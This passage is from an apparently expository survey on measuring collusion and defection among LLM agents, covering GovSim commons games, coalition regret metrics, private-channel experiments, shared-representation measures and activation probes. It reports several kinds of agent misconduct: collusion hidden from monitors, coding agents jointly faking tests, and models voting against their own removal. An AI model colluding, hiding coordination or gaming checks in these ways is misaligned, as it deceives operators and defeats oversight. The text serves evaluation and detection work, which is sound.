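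Another objection is that an agent may not pursue the goal in its prompt. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly didn't. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the system prompt midway through a run, but standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept to the old goal. Unclear wording can cause similar results. GPT-5-mini appeared to drift from its goal until the prompt included an explicit instruction to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held.

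An evaluator should therefore not assume whether or how a new instruction changes the agent's goal, but infer the goal from what the agent does next. This method still misses goals that a model acquired in training if the chosen situations never bring them out. Arike et al. and Everitt et al. tested only goals given in prompts.

The hardest objection to answer is that one utility function may predict the agents very well just because they have the same task. Even isolated copies of a model will all work towards the same result if they are given the same assignment. Testing the agents without communication helps address this objection. If the one-goal model predicts them equally well in that condition, its success doesn't show that they act together.

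Agents with different final goals can also share an intermediate one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect its target only through some intermediate result, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that result as towards the target. If one agent needs access to a server to fix a fault and another needs the same access to steal data, both will look as if access is their goal. If the evaluator stops the test once both agents have access, their goals will appear to match perfectly. The test has to continue long enough for the agents to use the access, and it should include choices in which an agent can help the group only by giving up progress on its own assignment.

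## Measuring defection and collusion inside the group

An agent defects if it chooses to benefit itself in a way that harms the group's objective, so evidence of defection has to show both the benefit and the harm. Shared-resource games give agents this choice, because an agent that takes less for itself leaves more for the group. Evidence of collusion has to show that several agents (a coalition) coordinated toward an end that violates the nominal objective.

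### Scoring a shared resource

The best-known of these games for language-model agents is GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its fishing version, the agents share a lake. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the game lasts twelve months unless the fish run out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses a variant in which the remaining fish double after each month's catch, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake is full and holds 100 units, the group can catch 50 units a month indefinitely.

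Suppose four agents share this lake. Three of them try to catch 10 units every month and the fourth tries to catch 25.

| Month | Fish in the lake | Total the agents try to catch | Sustainable catch per agent | Agents above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 11.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 8.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 55 | 3.75 | 4 |

The lake is empty by the end of the fourth month. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, score such games with five measures taken from GovSim:

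- **Survival time:** how many months the resource lasts.
- **Survival rate:** the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve months.
- **Gain:** the average amount that each agent collects in a run.
- **Inequality:** the Gini coefficient of the agents' catches, which is 0 when all are equal and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group takes everything.
- **Over-use:** the share of catches above the sustainable level.

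For catches *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>*, the Gini coefficient is

*G* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> |*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*| / (2*n* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>*)

In the first month of the example it is 90/440 = 0.20. Over the four months, 10 of the 16 attempted catches exceed the sustainable level, so over-use is 62.5%. But six of those ten belong to the three modest agents, who never changed what they did. The fourth agent caused the limit to fall below their usual catch. An evaluator should therefore record who exceeded the limit first, as well as how often the group exceeded it.

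The greedy agent does badly too. It collects at most 100 units, 75 in the first three months and up to 25 in the fourth, compared with 120 if it had caught 10 a month all year. Whether it gained from taking more depends on how many months the evaluator counts.

### One agent told to defect

Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran GovSim with four agents and made one uncooperative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several month-by-month plans for this agent, selected the most effective and revised it as the game went on. The plans covered greed, deception, threats, punishment, grabbing resources first and panic buying. The table compares fully cooperative groups with the average over all six behaviours.

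| Model | Months survived, all cooperative | Months survived, one uncooperative | Over-use, all cooperative | Over-use, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34.0% | 76.7% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24.4% | 31.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43.0% | 80.0% |

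Cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, although the abstract reports this of cooperative agents in general. Mistral 7B's cooperative groups collapsed after one month, so a defector could hardly make them collapse sooner. Defectors that were greedy or grabbed first caused the fastest collapse. Punishment did the least damage, since the punishing agent over-fished only after another agent had.

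Human annotators recognized the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 conversations. But the researchers had told the agent to defect, so the experiment measures how much damage one defector can do, not how often agents choose to defect. Such a group is most useful to evaluators for checking whether other measures detect a conflict that was introduced deliberately.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also average the five measures into a "system health" score out of 100, after dividing each by its maximum and reversing inequality and over-use so that lower values raise the score. The Mistral 7B groups that collapsed after one month scored 64. If the maximum is 12 months for survival and 120 units for gain, the published formula gives only about 35, mostly because the groups shared their small catch equally. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the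 same five measures with weights that favour survival and low over-use. Two studies can therefore rank the same groups differently, so it's better to report the measures separately.

### Over-use without an instruction to defect

Most groups in the original GovSim study failed even though no defector had been planted. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and the others failed mostly because they could not reason about the long-term consequences of what they took. An agent that takes too much because it doesn't understand that the resource will run out is not defecting in a meaningful sense.

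*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar failure in newer models. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) managed households that drew electricity from a shared reserve for 24 rounds. The prompt told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

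The reserve regenerates fastest at a certain level *S*\*, which is half its capacity. The main measure is the average shortfall below that level:

Reserve gap = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max(0, *S*\* − *S<sub>t</sub>*) / *S*\*

The researchers kept demand the same and slowed regeneration. When the reserve could regenerate as fast as the agents needed energy, the gap was at or near zero for all three models. It averaged between 0.13 and 0.36 when demand was 10% higher than the maximum regeneration rate, and between 0.39 and 0.58 when demand was 20% higher. At 20%, the agents effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

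Agents could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or contributing surplus energy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a planner acting for all four households would have preserved the reserve, and that four selfish households would have done so too if each valued the next round at least 94% as much as the current one. If they valued it only 90% as much, they would have emptied the reserve much as the models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The researchers say that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regenerates and a failure to coordinate could each have produced it. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but did not help the other two models.

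Coordination can also fail because the agents are too alike, as in Riedl's guessing game. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested GovSim without messages and changed only the agents' reasoning steps. The total gain was 207 in groups whose agents tried to predict one another, and 400 in groups whose agents worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and their public roles. Identical agents gain little from predicting one another, because they tend to make the same prediction and respond in the same way. However, the division-of-labour steps also included a suggestion to divide scarce resources into shares, which may have changed the agents' aims as well as their coordination.

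Before attributing over-use to defection, an evaluator should let one agent make every decision for the group. If that agent also empties the lake, the model may be unable to manage the resource. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the separate agents and tell each of them the sustainable limit. An agent that knows the limit, can keep to it and still exceeds it for its own benefit is much more likely to be defecting.

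### Changing who pays

A more direct test keeps the choice the same but changes who it harms. In Rehm's experiments, five agents shared a lake and could propose rules, written as short programs, that took effect if a majority approved. He tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3.

When there were enough fish, groups without rules lasted all twelve rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of runs. Groups that could make rules lasted that long without starvation in 75% of runs, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.21). When the lake could not feed five agents, almost every group failed with or without rules. Some proposed laws would have reduced demand by removing members, but the agents usually rejected those laws.

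Rehm compared how agents voted on their own proposed laws when the preview showed that the law would remove a peer and when it showed that the law would remove the agent itself. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to approve a law that removed themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85% of its own proposals when the preview named a peer and 3% when it named the agent itself.

These proposals arose in different circumstances, so Rehm also asked the models to vote on a fixed law while varying one note in the prompt. Under severe scarcity, they accepted their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a note about self-interest. The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots whichever note they received, so an evaluator could not have predicted the votes from those statements.

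### Regret

In the lake example, a bad result may come from one agent, several agents or an impossible task. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator can compare what happened with what the agents could have achieved. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) places the group's total reward on a scale from the lowest to the highest that any combination of actions could produce. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses similar comparisons for individual agents and coalitions.

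Their three tasks are assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the choices, and the joint objective is a known formula *F* that adds up the value of the combined result. In the ticket task, each agent claims one ticket or none. The group earns points for completing tickets, especially urgent ones, and loses points when an agent lacks the skills or time for its ticket or when two agents claim the same one. The agents discuss their plans for several rounds before choosing.

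Because the formula is known, an evaluator can calculate what a different choice would have earned without rerunning the agents. The **overall regret** is the group's loss compared with the best result:

Overall regret = (*F*<sub>best</sub> − *F*<sub>actual</sub>) / (*F*<sub>best</sub> − *F*<sub>worst</sub>)

The measure is 0 for the best result and 1 for the worst. When nobody can calculate the best result, the evaluator can use a normal run as the reference.

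An individual agent's regret is the reward it lost by not making its own best choice, given what everyone else did:

δ<sub>*i*</sub> = max<sub>*x*′</sub> *r<sub>i</sub>*(*x*′, others' choices) − *r<sub>i</sub>*(actual choices)

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the part of the joint reward credited to agent *i*. The **coalition regret** is the average of δ<sub>*i*</sub> over the coalition's members, and the **coalition advantage** is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition regret.

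Suppose the two agents in a coalition each have a regret of 0.1, while the two outsiders have regrets of 0.4 and 0.2. The coalition averages 0.1 and the outsiders 0.3, so the coalition advantage is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A positive value means the coalition's members came closer to their own best results than the outsiders did. Nakamura and colleagues sometimes rescale the advantage so that a tie is 0.5.

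The two agents may have a positive advantage simply because they chose well, so to show collusion the evaluator has to compare it with the same agents' advantage in runs where they had no chance to collude.

The advantage can also miss a successful coalition. Suppose a coalition claims a ticket worth 10 points and leaves an outsider one worth 4. If the outsider would get fewer than 4 points after the penalty for also claiming the first ticket, the 4-point ticket is its best available choice. Its regret is then zero, even though the coalition took the better ticket. An evaluator should therefore compare the agents' regrets and also compare their actual rewards with those in a normal run.

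Overall regret and the advantage detect different problems. In the hospital task, the researchers told some coalitions to increase their own reward. Those that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as in honest runs. The researchers told other coalitions to damage the system even if doing so reduced their own reward. With the supply agent's help, these coalitions raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 but lost reward themselves, so the advantage is a poor way to detect them.

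### Mixed objectives

A coalition may care about the operator's objective and its own at the same time. Nakamura and colleagues represent this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

*F*<sub>λ</sub> = (1 − λ)*F*<sub>n</sub> + λ*F*<sub>c</sub>

where *F*<sub>n</sub> is the nominal objective and *F*<sub>c</sub> is the coalition's. At λ = 0 the agents serve only the operator, and at λ = 1 only the coalition.

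Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 to the operator and 2 to the coalition, while a collusive plan is worth 6 and 8. The mixed values are 10 − 8λ for the honest plan and 6 + 2λ for the collusive one. These are equal at λ = 0.4, so a coalition that picks the plan with the higher mixed value will collude only if λ is above 0.4. Observing collusion therefore doesn't reveal whether λ is 0.5 or 1. Estimating λ more precisely requires observing choices with different trade-offs, as in any attempt to infer goals from behaviour.

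The agents don't calculate λ themselves. The researchers distinguish the λ specified in the prompt from the empirical λ that best describes what the agents do. Unprompted collusion is their term for cases where the specified value is zero and the empirical value is positive. Attempted collusion is when the agents are prompted to collude but their behaviour hardly reflects it.

### Scoring the messages

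Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, score the agents' conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. They averaged its scores across three sets of instructions. Under one set, the model judged whether collusion occurred, and under the other two it looked for attempts to influence or deceive agents in other channels.

Three people rated 36 of the conversations for comparison with the model's scores. The rank correlation between the model's scores and the median human rating was 0.67 on the general question, but 0.37 and 0.42 on the more specific ones. The raters also disagreed more with each other on the specific questions, and the model's agreement with the raters did not differ significantly from one rater's agreement with the other two. With only 36 conversations, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

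A more basic problem is that the scale may count honest coordination as collusion. On the general question, "clear coordination consistent with collusion" scores 3, and secrecy is one of the signs of a 4. Two honest agents with a private channel will probably use it to coordinate, which may be enough to raise their score. In the researchers' own example of unprompted collusion, which most people would call teamwork, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the other choose a different one so that they cover more ground.

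### The private-channel experiment

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel to see whether they would collude without being asked. The task instructions stayed the same, and nothing in the prompt hinted at collusion. In another condition, the prompt told the pair to maximize their joint reward. The researchers tested 19 models and compared each condition with runs that had only a public channel.

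| Change from the public-channel runs | Private channel, no prompt to collude | Private channel, prompt to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Message score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

Without a prompt to collude, the result for advantage is close to what chance would produce. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about 32% of the time. Under the same assumption, 15 or more would rise only about 1% of the time, so the prompt to collude probably had an effect.

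The researchers' own tests support this reading. They paired each private-channel run with a public-channel run of the same problem. Without a prompt to collude, adding the private channel reliably changed what the agents wrote, raising the message score by 0.51 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.71). It did not reliably help them at the others' expense. Their average advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

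The abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude is therefore too strong. The main text also presents the table as evidence of hidden collusion, in which the actions are collusive but the messages are not, while the appendix describes the opposite pattern. The confusion arises because any rise in advantage counts in the table, however small, but a rise in the message score counts only if it reaches a full point, which the average rise did not.

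The researchers then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 problems instead of 10. Its advantage rose by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30 (*p* = 0.02). They picked this model because it showed a large rise in the first experiment, and they describe the result as exploratory. The 50 problems also seem to include the original 10, which would exaggerate the effect. The result is still a good reason to test individual models more thoroughly, since an average over 19 models could hide a few that do collude.

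### When messages and actions disagree

Combining the two kinds of evidence gives four cases.

| | Coalition gains an advantage | No advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages suggest collusion** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **Messages look ordinary** | Possible hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Agents may try to collude and fail because they coordinate badly. When Nakamura and colleagues let colluding Kimi K2 agents choose before everyone else, the agents still passed up better choices and gained no significant advantage. Coalitions can also fail because they lack power. In the hospital task, groups made up only of department agents often failed to achieve their aims because they had few useful actions available.

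More sinister messages did not produce better results. A short instruction to maximize the pair's joint reward gave Kimi K2 agents a larger advantage than detailed instructions to deceive the others. Persuasive messages to outsiders usually helped the coalition, but in the worst cases they more than doubled its regret because the colluders competed for the same task.

Hidden collusion is harder to establish. Agents might agree in innocent-sounding language, hide signals in ordinary messages or use a channel that nobody recorded. Copies of one model might make matching choices without communicating. The advantage might also be due to luck, which the evaluator can check with more runs. Across the 19 models, changes in advantage and message score had no significant correlation, so neither measure can replace the other.

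An evaluator can test whether private messages matter by making them public. In one experiment, GPT-5.4-mini agents had instructions to collude. When a monitor reported their private arrangements to the whole group, their advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 points over 40 paired runs, a reduction of 3.38 points (95% interval 0.71 to 6.06). This drop is better evidence than a high message score because it shows that the advantage depended on keeping the arrangement private.

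### What the coalition measures assume

To use the formulas, the evaluator must know who is in the coalition. The researchers chose the pair in their experiments, but in a deployed system the evaluator has to find the coalition. Six agents can form 56 coalitions of at least two members that leave somebody out, and ten agents can form 1,012. With so many coalitions, one will probably have a large advantage by chance, so the evaluator should identify a suspected coalition in some runs and test it in others. Records of who contacted whom can narrow the search.

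These tasks also have only one round of choices. In longer work, an agent may give up a good task today in return for help tomorrow. Its regret would be high on the first day even though the arrangement benefits it overall. To calculate regret for the whole exchange, the evaluator must estimate how the work would have gone otherwise, which can no longer be calculated from a formula.

Finally, a private channel gives two agents more room to communicate as well as secrecy. They might do better just because they can exchange more information, without intending any harm. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge they could not fully separate these effects. An evaluator could add a condition in which the same two agents get an extra channel of the same size that everyone can read. If their advantage rises only when the channel is private, secrecy is the likelier explanation.

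### When every agent joins

Coalition advantage compares members with outsiders, so it is undefined if every agent joins the coalition. Suppose four coding agents are meant to fix faults and run honest tests, with a best possible score of 100 and a worst of 0. All four agree to fake the tests, and the group scores 40. The overall regret is 0.6, but there are no outsiders to average over. If the evaluation software treats the missing average as zero, the advantage will be zero or negative, which looks like evidence that nobody colluded.

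Such a group is united against its operator, and no honest agent is left to object or raise an alarm.

Agents that are bad at fixing faults could also score 40, so high overall regret does not by itself establish collusion. If the same agents score 90 with their communication channels closed, communication led to the loss, though perhaps only by wasting time or spreading a mistake. To establish collusion, the evaluator still has to test whether a different shared goal, such as passing inspection with the least work, predicts the agents' choices better than the nominal objective does.

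If one agent refuses to join, the advantage can be calculated again, but the outsiders' average is based on that agent alone. Its refusal also counts as internal conflict, as with the coding agent that alerted a human, so the evaluator should record which side followed the nominal objective.

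## Measuring what the agents represent in common

Even if a coalition left no suspicious messages, evaluators might detect it by questioning its members separately and finding that they all described the same plan. Evaluators can look for such shared representations directly, but the term "shared representation" has at least three meanings. Agents may have access to the same content, such as a plan in a common file. They may have learned the same convention from interacting with each other, such as a prefix that marks urgent messages. Or their models may have similar activations when they process the same text. Any of these can occur without the others, and each needs its own measurement.

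### Agreement on plans, facts and roles

Agents with access to the same plan file may not share the plan, because one may never have opened the file and another may have read an earlier version. *Communication to Completion* (2025) borrows the idea of a shared mental model from research on human teams, where it means the overlapping knowledge that helps members coordinate. It proposes a running score for agents, the Alignment Factor. However, a higher score also makes the agents in its framework work more efficiently, so the score is not an independent measurement.

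A more direct method is to ask each agent the same questions in a separate call and hide its answers from the other agents. The questions can cover facts (does the login test pass?), plans (what happens after the tests?) and roles (who merges the code?). Making these calls with a saved copy of each agent's context leaves the run undisturbed.

Some answers will match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

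κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two agents agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each gave its usual mix of answers at random.

Suppose an evaluator asks two agents whether each of 50 subtasks is finished. Both say yes to 35 and no to 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each says yes to half of those. They agree 80% of the time, but each also says yes 80% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the evaluator had instead asked which of three agents was responsible for each subtask, and both agents had named all three equally often, chance agreement would be only 1/3. The same 80% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.70.

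Even this correction is too weak for copies of one model, because they tend to make the same guesses. The evaluator should also ask isolated copies the same questions and use their rate of agreement as *p*<sub>e</sub>. If isolated copies agree on 74% of the subtasks, the corrected score falls to 0.06/0.26 = 0.23.

Language models that grade transcripts can also agree only because they are alike. This might explain the agreement in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), where two judges, both Claude models, chose the same label for 81% of 51,279 messages.

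### Private answers and public messages

Reading the agents' messages is a poor substitute for questioning them. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three agents had instructions to argue for a particular false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each agent without such instructions the question. They tested six models on questions from three datasets.

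With three adversaries present, the ordinary agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In public, they mostly ignored the claim or hedged. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, since the researchers acknowledge that the model labelling the messages could have missed implicit endorsements. The private answers were easier to label, and a judge model from another developer agreed with the original labels on 87.5% of them (kappa 0.82).

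In the private question, Huang and colleagues requested an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, so the agents might only have been summarizing what others said. The researchers therefore returned to the saved transcripts and asked for the agents' own view. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers. The researchers also asked what the group had concluded. In 13.7% of cases, an agent gave the false answer as the group's conclusion and the true one as its own.

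An evaluator should ask both questions, because a group can follow a common plan that some of its members think is wrong. Members can also agree on facts but have opposite goals, as when rival bidders agree about the deadline for a contract.

### Conventions learned through interaction

A convention is an arbitrary choice that works because everyone makes it, like driving on the left. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; later published in *Science Advances*) tested whether agents would develop one without being told to.

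Each population had 24 agents running the same model. The experiment repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Agents saw the results of their last five games, but the prompt didn't mention that they belonged to a population. Even so, every population came to use a single letter. Populations of Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about the fifteenth round, and Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged.

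Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. A test with only two letters, Q and M, showed how this happened. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from chance, but by their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time. They were responding differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An evaluator who tests agents only before they have any history would miss this kind of bias.

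The researchers also added agents that always played the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2 70B. These models are old, and the wide range is a reason not to assume a particular threshold for newer ones.

#### Do the agents just know the game?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the simulation's code favours whichever word last produced a match, which makes convergence trivial. They also argue that the models may be repeating what they learned about such games in training. When they described the rules to 14 models, most recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice.

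In their 2025 *Reply*, Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked assumed there were only two players. If agents had repeated their first successful choice, different pairs would have kept using different letters. A memorized script also would not explain why a committed minority can overturn a convention. The reply makes a convincing case that prior knowledge does not explain which letter a population adopts, but such knowledge could still help explain why the agents coordinate so readily.

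An evaluator can separate the two influences by running many groups that have no contact with each other. If a convention comes from a group's own history, two agents from the same group should match more often than two agents from different groups. For example, if half the groups settle on Q and half on M, agents match 100% of the time within groups and 50% of the time between them. But when agents chose from the whole alphabet, individual agents overwhelmingly preferred A from the start, and every population settled on it. Both rates would then be close to 100%, and the agreement would not be evidence that interaction produced the convention.

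The comparison understates the effect of interaction when groups develop the same bias. If 80% of groups settle on M and the rest on the other option, agents from different groups match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even though the bias arose from playing the game. The evaluator should therefore also record what agents choose before they have any history.

A convention is evidence of integration but not of a common goal. The agents in the naming game were told to maximize their own points, and drivers going to different places keep to the same side of the road. The experimenters decided which agents met, which *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) identifies as a limitation of many such studies. Conventions may spread differently among deployed agents that choose whom to contact.

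### Similar activations

Evaluators with access to the models' internals can compare activations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They give two models the same texts and record each model's activations at some layer, usually for the last token of each text. This produces a table for each model, *X* and *Y*, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's average, they calculate the linear version, which *Path to Intelligence* (2025) uses to compare a language model with recordings from human brains:

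CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) doesn't change when a model's activations are rescaled, reflected or rotated. For example, if two models each produce one number for each of three texts, and the first model's centred numbers are (−1, 0, 1), the CKA is 1 when the second model's are (−10, 0, 10) or (1, 0, −1), and 0 when they are (1, −2, 1). Ignoring these differences is useful for comparing models that store the same information in different ways. But two agents with opposite goals could also score 1, if one's activations encoded how good each outcome was and the other's encoded how bad it was.

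Models have many layers, so researchers calculate CKA for every pair of layers, one from each model, and then combine the results into a single score. Averaging all the pairs gives identical models a score below 1, because a model's early layers differ from its late ones. Matching each layer with its closest counterpart gives identical models a score of exactly 1.

*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared the representations of 23 open-weight models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. The pairs then played four cooperation games and did four writing tasks. In a game where one model guesses a word from the other's hint, the predicted number of correct guesses was about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. Similar pairs also earned more in a game about contributing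 to a common fund, but their writing was less varied. Similarity remained the strongest predictor when the researchers controlled for model size, family, tokenizer and whether the two models were identical.

The researchers measured similarity without any interaction between the models. Like the genetic similarity of aphids in a clone, this similarity is only a reason to expect cooperation. Models can resemble each other just because of how developers built them. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) found high similarity between corresponding layers of Llama 2 chat models of different sizes. But family does not reliably predict similarity, since the least similar pair in Potter and colleagues' study was two sizes of Gemma 3.

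### Copies that have never met

Evaluators can't compare agents that are copies of one model by giving them a standard set of texts. The same weights produce the same activations from the same text, apart from small numerical differences, so the copies get a similarity score of 1 whether they form a coalition or have never interacted. Evaluators have to record activations from each agent's own context during the run and compare them with activations from non-interacting copies given the same input.

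Suppose this produces the following (invented) scores.

| Copies compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Working together | 0.90 |
| Isolated, with the same task and files | 0.82 |
| Isolated, but shown the group's messages | 0.90 |

The last row shows that reading the messages was enough to make the agents more alike, although the first two rows alone suggest that working together did so. The extra similarity therefore reflects text that the agents have in common, which the evaluator could have found more easily in the logs.

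When copies of a model with frozen weights communicate only in text, anything they come to share has to arrive through their contexts, because a model's activations depend on its weights and its context. Activations can help show how a model interprets that text, but high similarity between copies' activations is not evidence that the copies act as one.

### Changing the shared memory

Agreement and similarity can come from a common cause, so the evaluator has to intervene to find out whether the agents use what they appear to share. For example, the evaluator can change a detail in the shared plan that no agent would guess, such as the name of the folder for finished work, and leave it unchanged for a comparison group. The evaluator then questions each agent separately and checks where it saves its files.

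An evaluator can test whether agents rely on a shared plan by changing the name of a folder in it. An agent that reports the new name and uses the new folder relies on the shared plan. If it reports the new name but keeps using the old folder, it has the updated plan but isn't following it, which could be a sign of conflict or just a mistake. If it does neither, it may be working from its own notes. The evaluator can also change the name in only one agent's copy of the plan. If the other agents then start using the new folder, the information must have passed between them.

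Huang and colleagues used adversaries to intervene in this way on the common message history. They selected questions for which the models almost never gave the chosen false answer unprompted. Without an adversary, only 0.6% of agents ended with that answer. One adversary raised the share to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. A common model can't explain the increase, because the groups without adversaries ran the same models.

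The ordinary agents also seem to have passed on the false answer. With three adversaries, an agent that didn't yet hold it had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if none of its ordinary peers held it, and a 66% chance if five or more did. This part is only a correlation, and an especially persuasive discussion could have influenced everyone at once. But it suggests that testing one altered message may underestimate how far a change can spread.

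### Agents that exchange internal states

Some experimental systems let agents exchange internal states instead of text, so a message log would not contain everything they exchange. *StateBridge* (2026) does this for agents that run the same model. Even though the weights are identical, the sender's final-layer activations are not in the form that the receiver takes as input, so the system first has to align them. An evaluator of such a system should record the transmitted states.

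Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration*, try to work out which "thoughts" agents have in common. They assume that hidden factors *Z* generate the agents' combined internal states *H*:

*H* = *f*(*Z*)

A factor belongs to an agent if changing it would change at least one number in that agent's state. In the paper's example, two agents consider how to get to the airport. One chooses a car because of speed and luggage, and the other chooses a train because of speed and punctuality. Speed is a shared factor, while luggage and punctuality are private.

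They prove that, under certain conditions, a method can separate shared factors from private ones for any pair of agents. The function *f* must be smooth and preserve all the information in *Z*, and the states must vary enough to show which factors affect which agent. The fitted model must also use as few connections as possible. Even then, the method doesn't determine what the factors represent. It could find one shared factor and two private ones, for example, without showing that the shared one is speed.

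In practice, Zheng and colleagues train a neural network to compress all the agents' states into a smaller set of factors, then give each agent the relevant ones to improve collaboration. An evaluator could look for subgroups by seeing which agents share which factors, but would have to check that this pattern differs from the one for isolated copies. The proofs don't establish that real language models meet the conditions.

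These methods don't measure synergy, the information that agents carry only jointly. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured it between attention heads, which are components within a single model. They recorded the strength of every head's output over 100 generated tokens, calculated synergy for each pair of heads and averaged the results over many prompts. They also compared the results with those from untrained networks, and disabled the most synergistic heads to test whether they mattered to the model's behaviour. A version for groups of agents would need similar steps. The evaluator would also have to decide how to line up the agents' records, because agents write at different times, while heads in one model all process the same token.

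### Probes on several agents

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize something from a model's activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe to each agent and combines the scores to detect collusion. It reports results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

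Probes trained on committee discussions were then tested on blackjack games in which the colluders signalled to each other covertly. The best method for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The probes transferred only partially to environments where agents colluded without being told to. Probes would be most useful in such cases, since in one of these environments the transcripts mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

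Mohsin and Rahman (2026) show in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that a high probe score can be misleading. In earlier tests, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused it. The table gives the results for committees of Qwen3-14B agents.

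| Probe separating colluders from refusers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained on colluders and honest agents, as Rose and colleagues did | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusers among the honest examples | 1.00 |
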